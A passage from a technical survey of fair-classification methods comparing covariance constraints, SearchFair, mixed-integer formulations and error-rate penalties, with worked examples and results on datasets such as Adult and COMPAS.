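The same number follows from the groups' mean scores, which are 0.75 and −0.75. As Khatti and colleagues show, the covariance always equals the gap in mean scores times the two groups' shares of the data:

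$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{N_A}{N}\cdot\frac{N_B}{N}\,(\bar z_A - \bar z_B) = \frac12\cdot\frac12\cdot 1.5 = 0.375$$

Since each score is a weighted sum of features, the covariance is linear in the weights:

$$\mathrm{Cov} = w^\top a, \qquad a = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\, x_i$$

The vector $a$ lists the covariance of each feature with the group. It depends only on the data, so it needs to be computed only once, before training. The constant $b$ drops out, again because the deviations add up to zero.

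Suppose a model has two features, schooling and hours worked, whose covariances with the group are 0.2 and 0.05. For the score to have zero covariance with the group, the weights must satisfy $0.2w_1 + 0.05w_2 = 0$, or $w_2 = -4w_1$. If the weight on schooling is positive, the weight on hours must be negative, even if people who work longer are more likely to repay. The constraint can therefore make a model offset one feature with another instead of ignoring the features linked to the group.

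### The training problem and its penalty form

For logistic regression, the constrained problem is

$$\min_w\ -\sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -c \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\, w^\top x_i \le c$$

The tolerance $c$ is the largest covariance the user will accept. The two inequalities confine the weights to the space between two parallel planes, so the problem stays convex and a standard solver can handle it. Setting $c = 0$ forces the groups' mean scores to be equal. If $c$ exceeds the covariance of the unconstrained model, the constraint has no effect.

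The method can handle several sensitive attributes by using one pair of inequalities for each. An attribute with several categories, such as race, needs one pair for each category. The constraint also works for linear and non-linear support vector machines, which are classifiers trained with a different loss.

The equivalent penalised form is

$$\min_w\ -\sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i) + \eta\,|\mathrm{Cov}|$$

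While the covariance is positive, the slope of this objective with respect to one person's score is

$$p_i - y_i + \eta\,\frac{s_i - \bar s}{N}$$

For the eight applicants, the fairness term pushes every score in group A down and every score in group B up, each with a force of $\eta/16$. For A2, it outweighs the log loss once $\eta$ exceeds 4.3. The prejudice remover pushes hardest on people near the threshold, whereas the covariance penalty pushes a score of 0.1 as hard as a score of 10.

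Because the covariance does not depend on $b$, training chooses $b$ to minimise the log loss alone, so the average predicted probability still equals the share of positive labels. The prejudice remover does not guarantee this, which is partly why it can move towards rejecting everyone. However, matching the average does not fix the number of people selected. About a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, so if the constraint flattens the scores, everyone's probability approaches 0.25 and nobody passes the usual threshold of 0.5.

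### Minimising covariance within a loss budget

US law allows an employer some disparate impact if it is necessary for the business, provided that no alternative achieves the same performance with less. To reflect this, Zafar and colleagues also reversed the problem:

$$\min_w\ |\mathrm{Cov}| \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(w) \le (1 + \gamma)\,L(w^*)$$

Here $L$ is the log loss, $w^*$ the weights of the unconstrained model and $\gamma$ the extra loss the user will tolerate, as a fraction of $L(w^*)$. The unconstrained model's log loss on the eight applicants is 4.13, so $\gamma = 0.1$ allows a loss of up to 4.55. The log loss normally has a single minimum, so $\gamma = 0$ normally returns the unconstrained model, although Zafar and colleagues write that it gives the greatest fairness possible without losing accuracy.

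A finer version gives each person a separate budget, $L_i(w) \le (1 + \gamma_i)L_i(w^*)$, to keep the fair model from disadvantaging people whom the unconstrained model accepts. According to Zafar and colleagues, $\gamma_i = 0$ guarantees that a person's probability of acceptance does not fall, but this holds only for people with a positive label. The unconstrained model accepts applicant A3, whose label is 0, so the budget would stop A3's probability from rising above 0.731 but allow it to fall. Zafar and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by requiring the accepted people's scores to stay positive.

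### The experiments on Adult and Bank

Zafar and colleagues began with 4,000 artificial people with two features each. They generated the sensitive attribute from a rotated copy of the features, so a smaller rotation meant a stronger link between group and label. Tightening the tolerance turned the decision boundary, and turned it further when the link was stronger. In effect, the constraint reversed the rotation that had created the disparity. The version with individual budgets both turned and shifted the boundary, which kept the protected people on the accepted side.

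They then turned to two real datasets, splitting each into 70% for training and 30% for testing five times and averaging the results.

| | Adult | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45,222 | 41,188 |
| Task | income above $50,000 | subscribes to a term deposit |
| Favoured group | men: 30,527, of whom 31% positive | under 25 or over 60: 1,978, of whom 34% positive |
| Other group | women: 14,695, of whom 11% positive | aged 25 to 60: 39,210, of whom 10% positive |

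The same tolerance $c$ permits a gap in mean scores nearly five times as large in Bank as in Adult, because Bank's two groups are much more unequal in size. The product of the groups' shares is 0.046 in Bank and 0.219 in Adult.

On both datasets, a smaller covariance went with a higher p%-rule value, and zero covariance corresponded to equal selection rates on the training data. Zafar and colleagues compared the covariance constraint with the prejudice remover and with preferential sampling, which resamples the training data before training an ordinary classifier. Preferential sampling did worst and never reached 80% on the p%-rule. The covariance constraint and the prejudice remover performed similarly, with the constraint slightly better on Adult and slightly worse on Bank. Zafar and colleagues published these results as curves, without exact figures. They cite the prejudice remover by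 its 2012 title but with the year and venue of the 2011 workshop, so it is unclear which version they ran.

They stress that the prejudice remover is group-aware and warn that this could lead to reverse discrimination. A group-aware model also has more freedom to close the gap, so a group-blind model that matches its accuracy is a stronger result than it appears from the similar curves.

The methods reached parity differently on the two datasets. On Adult, they rejected some men whom the unconstrained model had accepted and accepted more women. On Bank, they only rejected additional younger and older clients, because this reduced accuracy less. As Zafar and colleagues note, a bank might prefer finding new subscribers to losing likely ones. With the individual budgets, the classifier avoided such rejections by accepting more people from both groups, but it was less accurate at the same p%-rule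 value.

In a further test on Adult with race as the sensitive attribute, selection rates became nearly equal across categories, with a modest loss of accuracy. The exception was the category "Other", which has only 353 people, too few to estimate the covariance reliably.

### Zero covariance, unequal decisions

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the link between covariance and the p%-rule is only an empirical observation. It is easy to break. Suppose the eight applicants had these scores:

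| Group | Scores | Mean | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| B | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0 | 1 of 4 |

The mean scores are equal, so the covariance is zero and the constraint holds at every tolerance. The selection rates are still 3/4 and 1/4. One member of B has a score of 3, which offsets the lower scores of the three members whom the lender rejects.

Equal selection rates also don't guarantee a covariance close to zero, although Zafar and colleagues state that they do in a large enough sample. For example, if the scores are 3, 3, −1 and −1 in group A and 1, 1, −1 and −1 in group B, half of each group is selected but the covariance is 0.25. Copying these eight people a million times doesn't change the covariance. A tolerance below 0.25 would rule out this model although its decisions already satisfy demographic parity.

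The failures occur because a score has no upper or lower limit, whereas a decision is either 0 or 1. Yao and colleagues trace them to what they call large margin points, people whose scores are far from the threshold. These people dominate a mean of scores but count no more than anyone else in a selection rate. Khatti and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, the bound that relates the real gap to a sigmoid surrogate does not apply to the covariance. Yao and colleagues add that unbounded surrogates can make results vary a lot from one training sample to another.

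The covariance also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all the weights of the original eight-applicant model by 0.267 lowers its covariance from 0.375 to 0.1 without changing any decision. This raises the log loss from 4.13 to 4.87, which discourages the solution, but training can still shrink the weights to meet a tight tolerance. A given value of $c$ therefore does not guarantee any particular selection-rate gap.

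### The constraint as a relaxed step function

Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, arrived at the same constraint by another route, which shows how little it guarantees. They started from the selection rates and replaced the step function with straight lines. If every score lies between $-M$ and $M$, then

$$\frac{z}{M} \le \mathbb{1}(z > 0) \le 1 + \frac{z}{M}$$

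where $\mathbb{1}(z > 0)$ is 1 for a positive score and 0 otherwise. Applying the lower line to group A and the upper line to group B shows that if the demographic parity gap is at most $\Delta$, then

$$\bar z_A - \bar z_B \le M(1 + \Delta)$$

Swapping the groups gives the matching lower limit. Olfat and Aswani print the limit as $M(\Delta - 1)$, which is negative for any $\Delta$ below 1 and would rule out every model. This error does not affect their method, because they tune the limit.

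For the eight applicants, $M$ is 2, so perfect parity ($\Delta = 0$) implies only that the mean scores differ by at most 2. The actual difference is 1.5, so the model satisfies the condition even though its selection rates differ by 0.5. Olfat and Aswani call the relaxation "fairly weak".

They wanted parity at every threshold, which requires the groups' score distributions to match. Equal means are not enough for this, so they added a second constraint limiting the difference between the variances of the groups' scores. This constraint is not convex, so their algorithm solves a series of convex approximations that lead to a local minimum.

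They compared the two constraints on 6,497 wines, grouped into white and red, and on 1,000 German credit applicants, grouped into renters and homeowners. Adding a mild variance constraint often improved both parity across thresholds and the ranking of cases. A stronger one usually improved parity further but made the ranking worse.

Matching variances does not rule out the counterexample above, since both groups' scores have a variance of 3. The groups differ in skewness: one has a long tail of low scores and the other a long tail of high scores. The extra constraint is probably most useful when the scores are roughly bell-shaped, because mean and variance then describe most of the distribution.

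### Which relaxations fail, and why

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) give the most thorough critique in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*. They examined the covariance constraint and one by Donini and colleagues that differs from it only by a constant factor, and found that both have two weaknesses.

The first is that the constant $b$ has no effect on the constraint, although it has a large effect on the decisions. Adding 1.5 to every score in the original example leaves the covariance at 0.375, but all of group A and three members of group B now get loans, which gives a p%-rule value of 75%. If we subtract 1.5 instead, only A1 gets a loan, and the p%-rule value is zero. Ignoring the threshold suited Olfat and Aswani, who sought parity at all thresholds, but a lender with one fixed threshold can't use the constraint to distinguish between these models.

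The second weakness appears in flexible models. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from Adult, using a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which allows a curved decision boundary. When they regularised the model only lightly, changing the fairness tolerance had no effect on the demographic parity gap. A flexible model can equalise the mean scores by pushing a few people's scores far up or down while leaving the other decisions unchanged. Stronger regularisation prevents this, and the tolerance then works as intended.

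Donini and colleagues guarantee that the real gap is close to the relaxed one if a certain condition holds. Lohaus and colleagues object that the condition is not convex, so one can check it only after training, when one could measure the real gap directly.

Other relaxations also have problems. In a second 2017 paper, Zafar and colleagues replaced the step function with $\min(0, z)$ to control error rates. This follows the real gap more closely but makes the problem non-convex. A method by Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) keeps the problem convex by using one curve above the step function and another below it, and it provides bounds on the real gap. On an artificial dataset, Lohaus and colleagues found that no model could satisfy its two constraints if the permitted gap was 1.13 or less. Since a gap in selection rates can never exceed 1, the method gave no useful guarantee on that dataset.

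Another option is to approximate the step function closely and accept a non-convex problem. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) replaces each decision with $\tanh(k \max(0, z))$, which is zero for negative scores and rises towards 1 for positive ones. On the zero-covariance counterexample, where the real gap is 0.5, this surrogate gives a gap of 0.32 at $k = 1$ and 0.50 at $k = 3$. Raising $k$ involves the same trade-off as steepening a sigmoid.

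### SearchFair

Lohaus and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps a convex relaxation but does not rely on its value to certify fairness. Their method, SearchFair, solves

$$\min_f\ L(f) + \lambda R(f) + \beta\,\Omega(f)$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\Omega$ a regulariser such as the squared length of the weight vector, and $R$ a convex approximation of the signed gap. The absolute value is missing on purpose. If the unconstrained model favours group A, raising $\lambda$ first shrinks A's advantage and eventually gives group B the advantage. Somewhere in between, the gap should be zero.

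This argument requires the gap to change without jumps. The squared length makes the objective strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. The objective therefore has exactly one minimum, which moves only slightly when $\lambda$ changes slightly. Lohaus and colleagues prove that the distance between the models for two values of $\lambda$ is at most a constant times the square root of the difference between the values. If, in addition, almost nobody has a score of exactly zero, the real gap is a continuous function of $\lambda$, so if it is positive at one value and negative at another, it must be zero somewhere between them.

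SearchFair finds this point by bisection. It trains models at $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, which usually have gaps of opposite sign. It then trains a model at the midpoint and keeps the half of the interval where the sign changes. Ten rounds narrow the interval to about a thousandth of its original width. If the two starting models favour the same group, the user has to pick other starting values or another relaxation.

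The guarantee concerns the gap in the whole population, but the method measures the gap on a sample. It also doesn't ensure accuracy, since a model that rejects everyone has a gap of zero. Lohaus and colleagues give conditions under which a fair and accurate model exists, but only for classifiers based on similarity to stored examples.

They tested SearchFair on six datasets with ten repetitions each. All the models used the hinge loss, the usual loss for support vector machines, rather than the log loss, and none received the sensitive attribute. The covariance constraint had a tolerance of zero. Each cell below gives the demographic parity gap and then the accuracy on test data. The last column is the accuracy of predicting the same label for everyone.

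| Dataset, model | Unconstrained | Covariance constraint | SearchFair | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 0.25 / 0.84 | 0.21 / 0.84 | 0.02 / 0.81 | 0.52 |
| CelebA, RBF | 0.20 / 0.85 | 0.17 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.17 / 0.81 | 0.03 / 0.77 | 0.02 / 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Dutch census, RBF | 0.16 / 0.81 | 0.13 / 0.80 | 0.02 / 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Adult, linear | 0.25 / 0.81 | 0.00 / 0.76 | 0.00 / 0.76 | 0.76 |
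| Adult, RBF | 0.21 / 0.82 | 0.20 / 0.82 | 0.01 / 0.76 | 0.76 |
| COMPAS, linear | 0.20 / 0.66 | 0.03 / 0.58 | 0.03 / 0.55 | 0.54 |
| COMPAS, RBF | 0.20 / 0.68 | 0.12 / 0.65 | 0.07 / 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Communities, linear | 0.65 / 0.84 | 0.15 / 0.73 | 0.01 / 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Communities, RBF | 0.67 / 0.86 | 0.45 / 0.80 | 0.02 / 0.68 | 0.66 |

The clearest evidence against the covariance constraint comes from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The task is to predict from 38 descriptive labels whether the person is smiling, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The linear model trained with the constraint had a gap of only 0.02 in mean scores but 0.21 in selection rates. SearchFair's linear model had a gap of 0.42 in mean scores but only 0.02 in selection rates, and it lost three points of accuracy.

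The results on the other datasets are less favourable to SearchFair than its low gaps suggest. On Adult, it was only as accurate as a constant prediction, and its linear models were barely more accurate than that on Communities, a dataset on crime rates, and COMPAS, which concerns reoffending. On COMPAS, the linear model with the covariance constraint matched SearchFair's gap and was three points more accurate. On German credit data, even the unconstrained models had a gap of only 0.05, so there was little to correct. A non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues was about as fair as SearchFair overall.

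The tuning procedure also put the covariance constraint at a disadvantage. Lohaus and colleagues chose the regularisation strength that gave the highest accuracy, which favours flexible models that can evade the constraint. When they instead chose the fairest model among those with at least 90% of the best accuracy, the covariance constraint was as fair as SearchFair on most datasets, though it still failed on CelebA with a linear model. They object that this makes it unclear whether the constraint or the tuning produced the fairness. That is a reasonable objection for research, but a practitioner who only needs a fair model may not mind.

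### Exact and strong convex formulations

Researchers in mathematical optimisation have tried to solve the original problem with the real selection rates. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk, 2024) gives each person a variable that is 1 if their score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The demographic parity gap is then the difference between the groups' averages of this variable. The resulting mixed-integer problem combines continuous weights with these 0-or-1 variables. A solver handles it by branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and discards those that cannot beat the best solution so far.

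Branch and bound needs a good lower bound for each case, which normally comes from letting the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. In the standard formulation, this bound is useless because one can set every variable to 1/2 and keep the weights of the unconstrained model. Both groups then appear to have a selection rate of one half, so the penalty disappears and the bound equals the loss of a model that ignores fairness.

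Deza and colleagues obtain a better bound by tying each person's variable to that person's loss. In their relaxation, a half-accepted person counts as an average of two people, one with a score of zero or less and one with a score of zero or more, whose scores average to the person's actual score. Applicant A1 has a score of 2, a label of 1 and a loss of 0.127. Of the pairs that average 2, scores of 0 and 4 give the lowest average loss. Their losses are 0.693 and 0.018, so treating A1 as half accepted raises the loss to 0.356. Because fractional values now add to the loss, the relaxation takes account of accuracy and parity together, whereas the covariance constraint approximates the parity measure without reference to the loss.

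This relaxation is convex, so one can also use its solution directly as a classifier. On an artificial dataset like the one in the 2017 experiments, Deza and colleagues plotted the training objective against a single weight. The covariance version had its minimum near a weight of zero, which gives everyone the same score. The curve for the new relaxation followed the true objective more closely, and its minimum gave a better balance of accuracy and parity.

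They then trained logistic regressions on 1,000 people from CelebA, half for training and half for testing, and compared the methods at a single threshold. The exact method took a few minutes and had the best trade-off on the training data, but it generalised less well. Models that satisfy the exact parity constraint tend to place many people very close to the threshold, where a small change in their features reverses the decision. This happens less with the covariance constraint because it depends on the size of the scores.

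To counter it, Deza and colleagues required parity at several thresholds around zero, even though only one threshold mattered for decisions. With 15 thresholds, their convex relaxation did about as well as the exact method on test data. It also reached levels of parity that the covariance constraint and the method by Wu and colleagues could not reach at any setting. The results are curves, as in the 2017 paper, so the gain in accuracy can't be given as a single number.

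In a test on 2,000 people from the Adult dataset, with parity measured across thresholds from −5 to 5, the relaxation had a somewhat better trade-off between log loss and parity than the reductions method, which trains a series of reweighted classifiers. The relaxation took 50 seconds on average, compared with 103 for the reductions method. Refining the relaxation's solution one weight at a time produced still fairer models but took 188 seconds.

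These experiments are small. With many thresholds, the exact method did not scale well beyond 100 people, and even with 100 it often reached a one-hour time limit. The convex relaxation is much faster, but it needs extra variables for every person and threshold. The covariance constraint adds only two inequalities to an ordinary logistic regression, whatever the size of the dataset.

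## Penalising gaps in error rates

The prejudice remover and the covariance constraint both aim for equal selection rates, which makes more sense when the labels are biased than when they are reliable. If the labels record what happened, equalising selection rates can mean rejecting qualified people. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) warn in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* that this risks reverse discrimination. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the 2009 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam because they differed by race. When the labels are reliable, Zafar, Valera and colleagues recommend comparing the groups' error rates instead.

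Their example has six pedestrians whom the police might stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Two of the three men and two of the three women are armed. A hypothetical classifier selects two men and two women, so the selection rates are equal. Both selected men are armed, but only one of the selected women is, and the classifier misses the other armed woman. All its errors are therefore about women.

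### Disparate mistreatment

Zafar and colleagues call unequal error rates between groups disparate mistreatment. The rate compared can be the overall error rate, the false positive rate (the share of people with a negative label whom the model accepts), the false negative rate (the share of people with a positive label whom it rejects), or the share of acceptances or of rejections that are wrong. If the groups differ in how often the label is positive, no useful but imperfect classifier can equalise all of these at once.

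For the eight applicants, the gaps in false positive rate and false negative rate are both 0.5, because the model wrongly accepts A3 and wrongly rejects B2. The false negative gap always equals the true positive gap in size, since a group's false negative and true positive rates add up to 1.

The method adapts the covariance constraint by counting only the people whom the model misclassifies. With labels recoded as 1 and −1, it replaces each score $z_i$ with

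$$g_i = \min(0,\ y_i z_i)$$

This is zero for a correct decision. For a wrong one, it is minus the distance between the score and the threshold. The constraint is

$$-c \le \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - \bar s)\, g_i \le c$$

To target false positives, one sets $g_i$ to zero for everyone with a positive label, and to target false negatives, one sets it to zero for everyone with a negative label. To target equalised odds, one applies both constraints.

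In the example, only A3 and B2 have a nonzero $g_i$, and both values are −1. Over all errors, their contributions cancel and the covariance is 0, which is consistent with the two groups' equal accuracy. Counting only false positives gives $0.5 \times (-1)/8 = -0.0625$, and counting only false negatives gives 0.0625.

The 2017 formula has a flaw, which Zafar and colleagues corrected in a 2019 journal version. It divides each group's false positives by the size of the whole group instead of the number of members with negative labels. Suppose groups A and B have 100 members each, 80 in A and 40 in B have negative labels, and the model wrongly accepts eight people from each group, all with a score of 1. The false positive rates are 10% and 20%, yet the covariance is zero. The corrected version computes the sum and the mean $\bar s$ only over people with negative labels, and gives a covariance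 of 0.022.

### The convex-concave form and its solver

$g_i$ is concave because it is the minimum of two linear functions of the weights. (Zafar and colleagues call it convex, but this error does not affect the method.) The covariance multiplies $g_i$ by a positive number for one group and a negative number for the other, so the constraint has both a concave and a convex part. Ordinary convex solvers can't handle this combination.

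Zafar and colleagues use a heuristic by Shen and colleagues for such convex-concave problems. It replaces the part that makes the constraint non-convex with its tangent at the current weights, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new solution. The simplified constraint is at least as strict as the original, so weights that satisfy it also satisfy the original. However, the procedure may not find the best solution, and unlike the demographic parity version, it does not guarantee Pareto optimality even in loss and covariance.

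### Three artificial datasets

Zafar and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with two features and 10,000 people, 2,500 for each combination of group and label. The models in this table did not take group membership as an input. Each gap is the rate in group 0 minus the rate in group 1.

| Unconstrained model's errors | Constraint on | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
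|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal false positives only | none | 0.85 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| | false positives | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Each group worse on one rate | none | 0.78 | −0.16 | 0.19 |
| | both | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Group 0 worse on both rates | none | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| | false positives | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| | false negatives | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| | both | 0.69 | −0.01 | 0.06 |

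If each group is worse on one error rate, the model is in effect too lenient with one group and too harsh with the other. A single constraint then closes both gaps, because correcting the leniency lowers one rate and raises the other. On this dataset, a version of the constrained model that used group membership as an input had an accuracy of 0.80, higher than the unconstrained model without that input. The two groups' data have the same shape, but group 1 lies three units higher on the second feature, and a model that uses group membership can correct for this shift.

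If one group is worse on both error rates, that group is harder to classify, and reducing the gap in one rate widens the gap in the other. Closing both gaps lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2017. In the 2019 rerun by Zafar and colleagues, accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.58, and the model accepted about nine in ten people from each group. Half of each group has a positive label in these data, so the corrected formula only rescales the covariance. The solver or the choice of tolerance is therefore more likely than the formula to have caused the difference between the two results.

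### Penalties on mean scores among people with the same label

A simpler approach keeps the problem convex. Bechavod and Ligett (2017), in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, whose first version had the title *Learning Fair Classifiers*, compare the groups' mean scores among people who share a label. For false positives, the absolute penalty is

$$R_{FP} = \left|\bar z_{A,0} - \bar z_{B,0}\right|$$

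where $\bar z_{A,0}$ is the mean score of the members of A whose label is 0. The squared penalty is the square of the same difference. The penalties for false negatives use people with label 1. The full objective for logistic regression is

$$\min_w\ -\sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid x_i) + c_1 R_{FP} + c_2 R_{FN} + q\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Among the applicants who would default, A3 and A4 score 1 and −1, a mean of 0, and B3 and B4 score −1 and −2, a mean of −1.5. The absolute penalty is therefore 1.5 and the squared penalty is 2.25. Both penalties are the same for the applicants who would repay, whose group means are 1.5 and 0.

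Both penalties lower the scores of group A's defaulters and raise those of group B's, but they behave differently as the gap closes. The absolute penalty pushes each defaulter's score with a constant force of $c_1/2$. The squared penalty's force is $c_1$ times the remaining difference, so it is three times as strong at the start, when the difference is 1.5, and shrinks to zero as the gap closes. The absolute penalty can therefore equalise the means exactly at a finite penalty weight, while the squared one usually leaves a small difference. For B3, the absolute penalty's upward push outweighs the log loss once $c_1$ exceeds 0.54, even though B3 would not repay.

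These means include correctly classified people, which keeps the penalty convex. As with the covariance constraint, equal means don't guarantee equal rates. Including only errors doesn't fully solve this, since one false positive with a score of 4 counts as much as four with a score of 1. Padh and colleagues plotted the demographic parity gap for a family of linear classifiers on a small artificial dataset, and neither the linear relaxation nor the one based on $\min(0, z)$ followed it closely.

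Bechavod and Ligett allow for this in their training procedure. They train models at a series of penalty weights, choosing the L2 strength by cross-validation for each. They then keep the model with the lowest sum of error rate and actual error-rate gaps on the training data, so the penalty only has to produce good candidate models.

### COMPAS before and after

Both groups of researchers used COMPAS, the records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, that the news organisation ProPublica collected. The task is to predict whether a person will reoffend within two years, so the positive prediction is the unfavourable one. The data cover 3,175 black defendants, of whom 52% reoffended, and 2,103 white defendants, of whom 39% did. The features are age, sex, race, number of prior offences and severity of the charge, and all the models are group-aware because they use race.

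In the 2017 experiment, unconstrained logistic regression wrongly flagged 35% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 17% of the white ones. It failed to flag 31% of the black defendants who did reoffend and 61% of the white ones. The table gives absolute gaps for models that target both rates.

| Experiment | Method | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
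| Zafar, 2017 (50% of data for training) | Unconstrained | 0.668 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| | Covariance of errors | 0.661 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| | Group thresholds | 0.645 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bechavod and Ligett (70%) | Unconstrained | 0.672 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| | Absolute penalty | 0.654 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| | Squared penalty | 0.661 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Zafar, 2019 (70%) | Unconstrained | 0.664 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| | Covariance of errors | 0.654 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
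| | Group thresholds | 0.632 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

In the 2017 figures, the squared penalty is clearly better than the covariance of errors, with the same accuracy and about a quarter of the false negative gap. Bechavod and Ligett note that the figures for the rival methods came from settings tuned on the test set, which favours those methods, but their own models had more training data. With half of the data used for training, the squared penalty had an accuracy of 0.659 and gaps of 0.01 and 0.05, which is still better than the 2017 constraint.

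The lead mostly disappears in the 2019 figures, for which Zafar and colleagues used more training data and the corrected formula. The correction matters here because the groups reoffend at different rates. Their false negative gap fell to 0.03, the same as with the squared penalty, and their accuracy was 0.7 points lower, although their unconstrained model was also 0.8 points less accurate.

They also tested the constraint on police stops in New York, predicting whether officers would find a weapon. Unconstrained logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.751 and error-rate gaps of 0.27 and 0.12. With both constraints, a model that took race as an input had an accuracy of 0.726 and gaps of 0.07 and 0.07, while a group-blind model had an accuracy of 0.642 and gaps of 0.05 and 0.04. On these data, avoiding disparate treatment lowered accuracy by a further eight percentage points.

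Bechavod and Ligett tested their penalties on three other datasets. On Adult, the absolute penalty cut the false negative gap between men and women from 0.39 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy from 0.800 to 0.776, not far above the accuracy of predicting a low income for everyone. On Taiwanese credit card defaults, the gaps were at most 0.05 without a penalty. On law students' bar exam results, the false positive gap fell from 0.16 to 0.01 and accuracy from 0.951 to 0.950. If about 95% of the students pass, as these accuracies suggest, a model that predicts a pass for everyone would be about as accurate and have no gaps at all.

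### The linear constraint and its preprocessing form

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, start from a general definition: a model is fair if its average loss on people with a positive label is about the same in both groups. If the loss counts errors, this is equal opportunity. If one replaces the error count with the linear function $(1 - y_i z_i)/2$, it becomes equality of the groups' mean scores among people with a positive label. The training problem is then

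$$\min_w\ \sum_i \ell(w; x_i, y_i) + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad |w^\top u| \le \epsilon$$

where $u$ is the difference between the two groups' average feature vectors among people with a positive label. The quantity $w^\top u$ is the same difference in mean scores that Bechavod and Ligett penalise for false negatives, so the two methods differ mainly in using a constraint or a penalty. For the eight applicants it is 1.5.

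For a linear model with $\epsilon = 0$, one can enforce the constraint by changing the data. The condition $w^\top u = 0$ fixes one weight in terms of the others. Solving it for the feature $i$ with the largest difference $|u_i|$ and substituting the result into the score gives a model without that feature, in which the others become

$$\tilde x_j = x_j - x_i\,\frac{u_j}{u_i}$$

Suppose that among good payers, members of A have on average 2 more years of schooling than members of B and work 0.5 more hours. The new feature is hours minus 0.25 times schooling, and its mean difference is $0.5 - 0.25 \times 2 = 0$. Any linear model trained on the transformed features satisfies the constraint, whatever its loss. (The preprint of the paper prints the fraction upside down, which would not equalise the means.)

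When $s$ is a feature, this amounts to centring the features. If $s$ is 1 in A and 0 in B, its mean difference is 1, and eliminating it gives $\tilde x_j = x_j - s\,u_j$. This subtracts the groups' difference from every feature for members of A, so the average good payer is at the same point in both groups. The resulting score is an ordinary linear score with a constant subtracted for group A, much like a separate threshold for each group. If $s$ is not a feature, the transformation still aligns the means, but by mixing features together, and the model remains group-blind.

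Donini and colleagues also bound the error of the linear approximation. The real gap in true positive rates is at most half the difference in mean scores plus a term $\hat\Delta$, which measures how far the scores are on average from 1 for accepted people and −1 for rejected ones. For the eight applicants, the bound is $0.75 + 0.25 = 1$, which guarantees nothing because no gap can exceed 1. On the five real datasets, $\hat\Delta$ was between 0.03 and 0.06, so the bound was useful there.

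They compared linear support vector machines without the sensitive attribute on those datasets. Each cell gives accuracy, then the gap in true positive rates.

| Dataset | Unconstrained | Covariance of errors | Linear constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.75 / 0.11 | 0.67 / 0.05 | 0.75 / 0.05 |
| COMPAS | 0.73 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.07 |
| Adult | 0.78 / 0.10 | 0.76 / 0.05 | 0.75 / 0.01 |
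| German credit | 0.71 / 0.16 | 0.62 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.06 |
| Drug use | 0.79 / 0.25 | 0.66 / 0.06 | 0.79 / 0.10 |

The linear constraint did better on most datasets, and on three of them it did not reduce accuracy. On Adult, it was no more accurate than predicting a low income for everyone, which has a gap of zero by definition.

The ranking reverses in the 2019 comparison by Zafar and colleagues. With race as a feature on COMPAS, the linear constraint had an accuracy of 0.649 and a false negative gap of 0.09, against 0.656 and 0.01 for the covariance of errors. Each method did better in its designers' experiments. The accuracies on COMPAS, 0.73 in one paper and 0.65 in the other, also show that data preparation differed greatly between the two papers.

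### Small cells and biased labels

An error rate is estimated from fewer people than a selection rate, because it uses only the group members with a particular label. In COMPAS, 822 white defendants reoffended, so a test set of half the data contains about 411 of them. With false negative rates near 45%, the gap in this rate between black and white defendants has a standard error of about 0.03 on one test set. Averaging over several random splits reduces this error only partly, because the splits reuse the same people. Differences of one or two hundredths between the methods in the COMPAS table are therefore not meaningful.

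A shortage of examples also affects training. In their 2017 paper, Zafar and colleagues suggest that their constraint left a gap because 2,639 training examples were too few to estimate the covariance reliably. Donini and colleagues prove a guarantee for their general method in which the error in the fairness gap varies inversely with the square root of the number of people with a positive label in each group. A group with 100 such people contributes ten times as much uncertainty as one with 10,000.

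Donini and colleagues also halved the training data for Arrhythmia, a medical dataset with 279 features. The true positive gap of an ordinary sparse linear model (the lasso) rose from 0.11 to 0.15. With the transformed features it stayed at 0.03, although accuracy dropped from 0.77 to 0.71. The constraint still worked with less data, but this test covers only one dataset and two groups. With more groups, the number of examples per group and label shrinks quickly. The race category "Other" in Adult was already too small for the covariance constraint, and it contains even fewer high earners.

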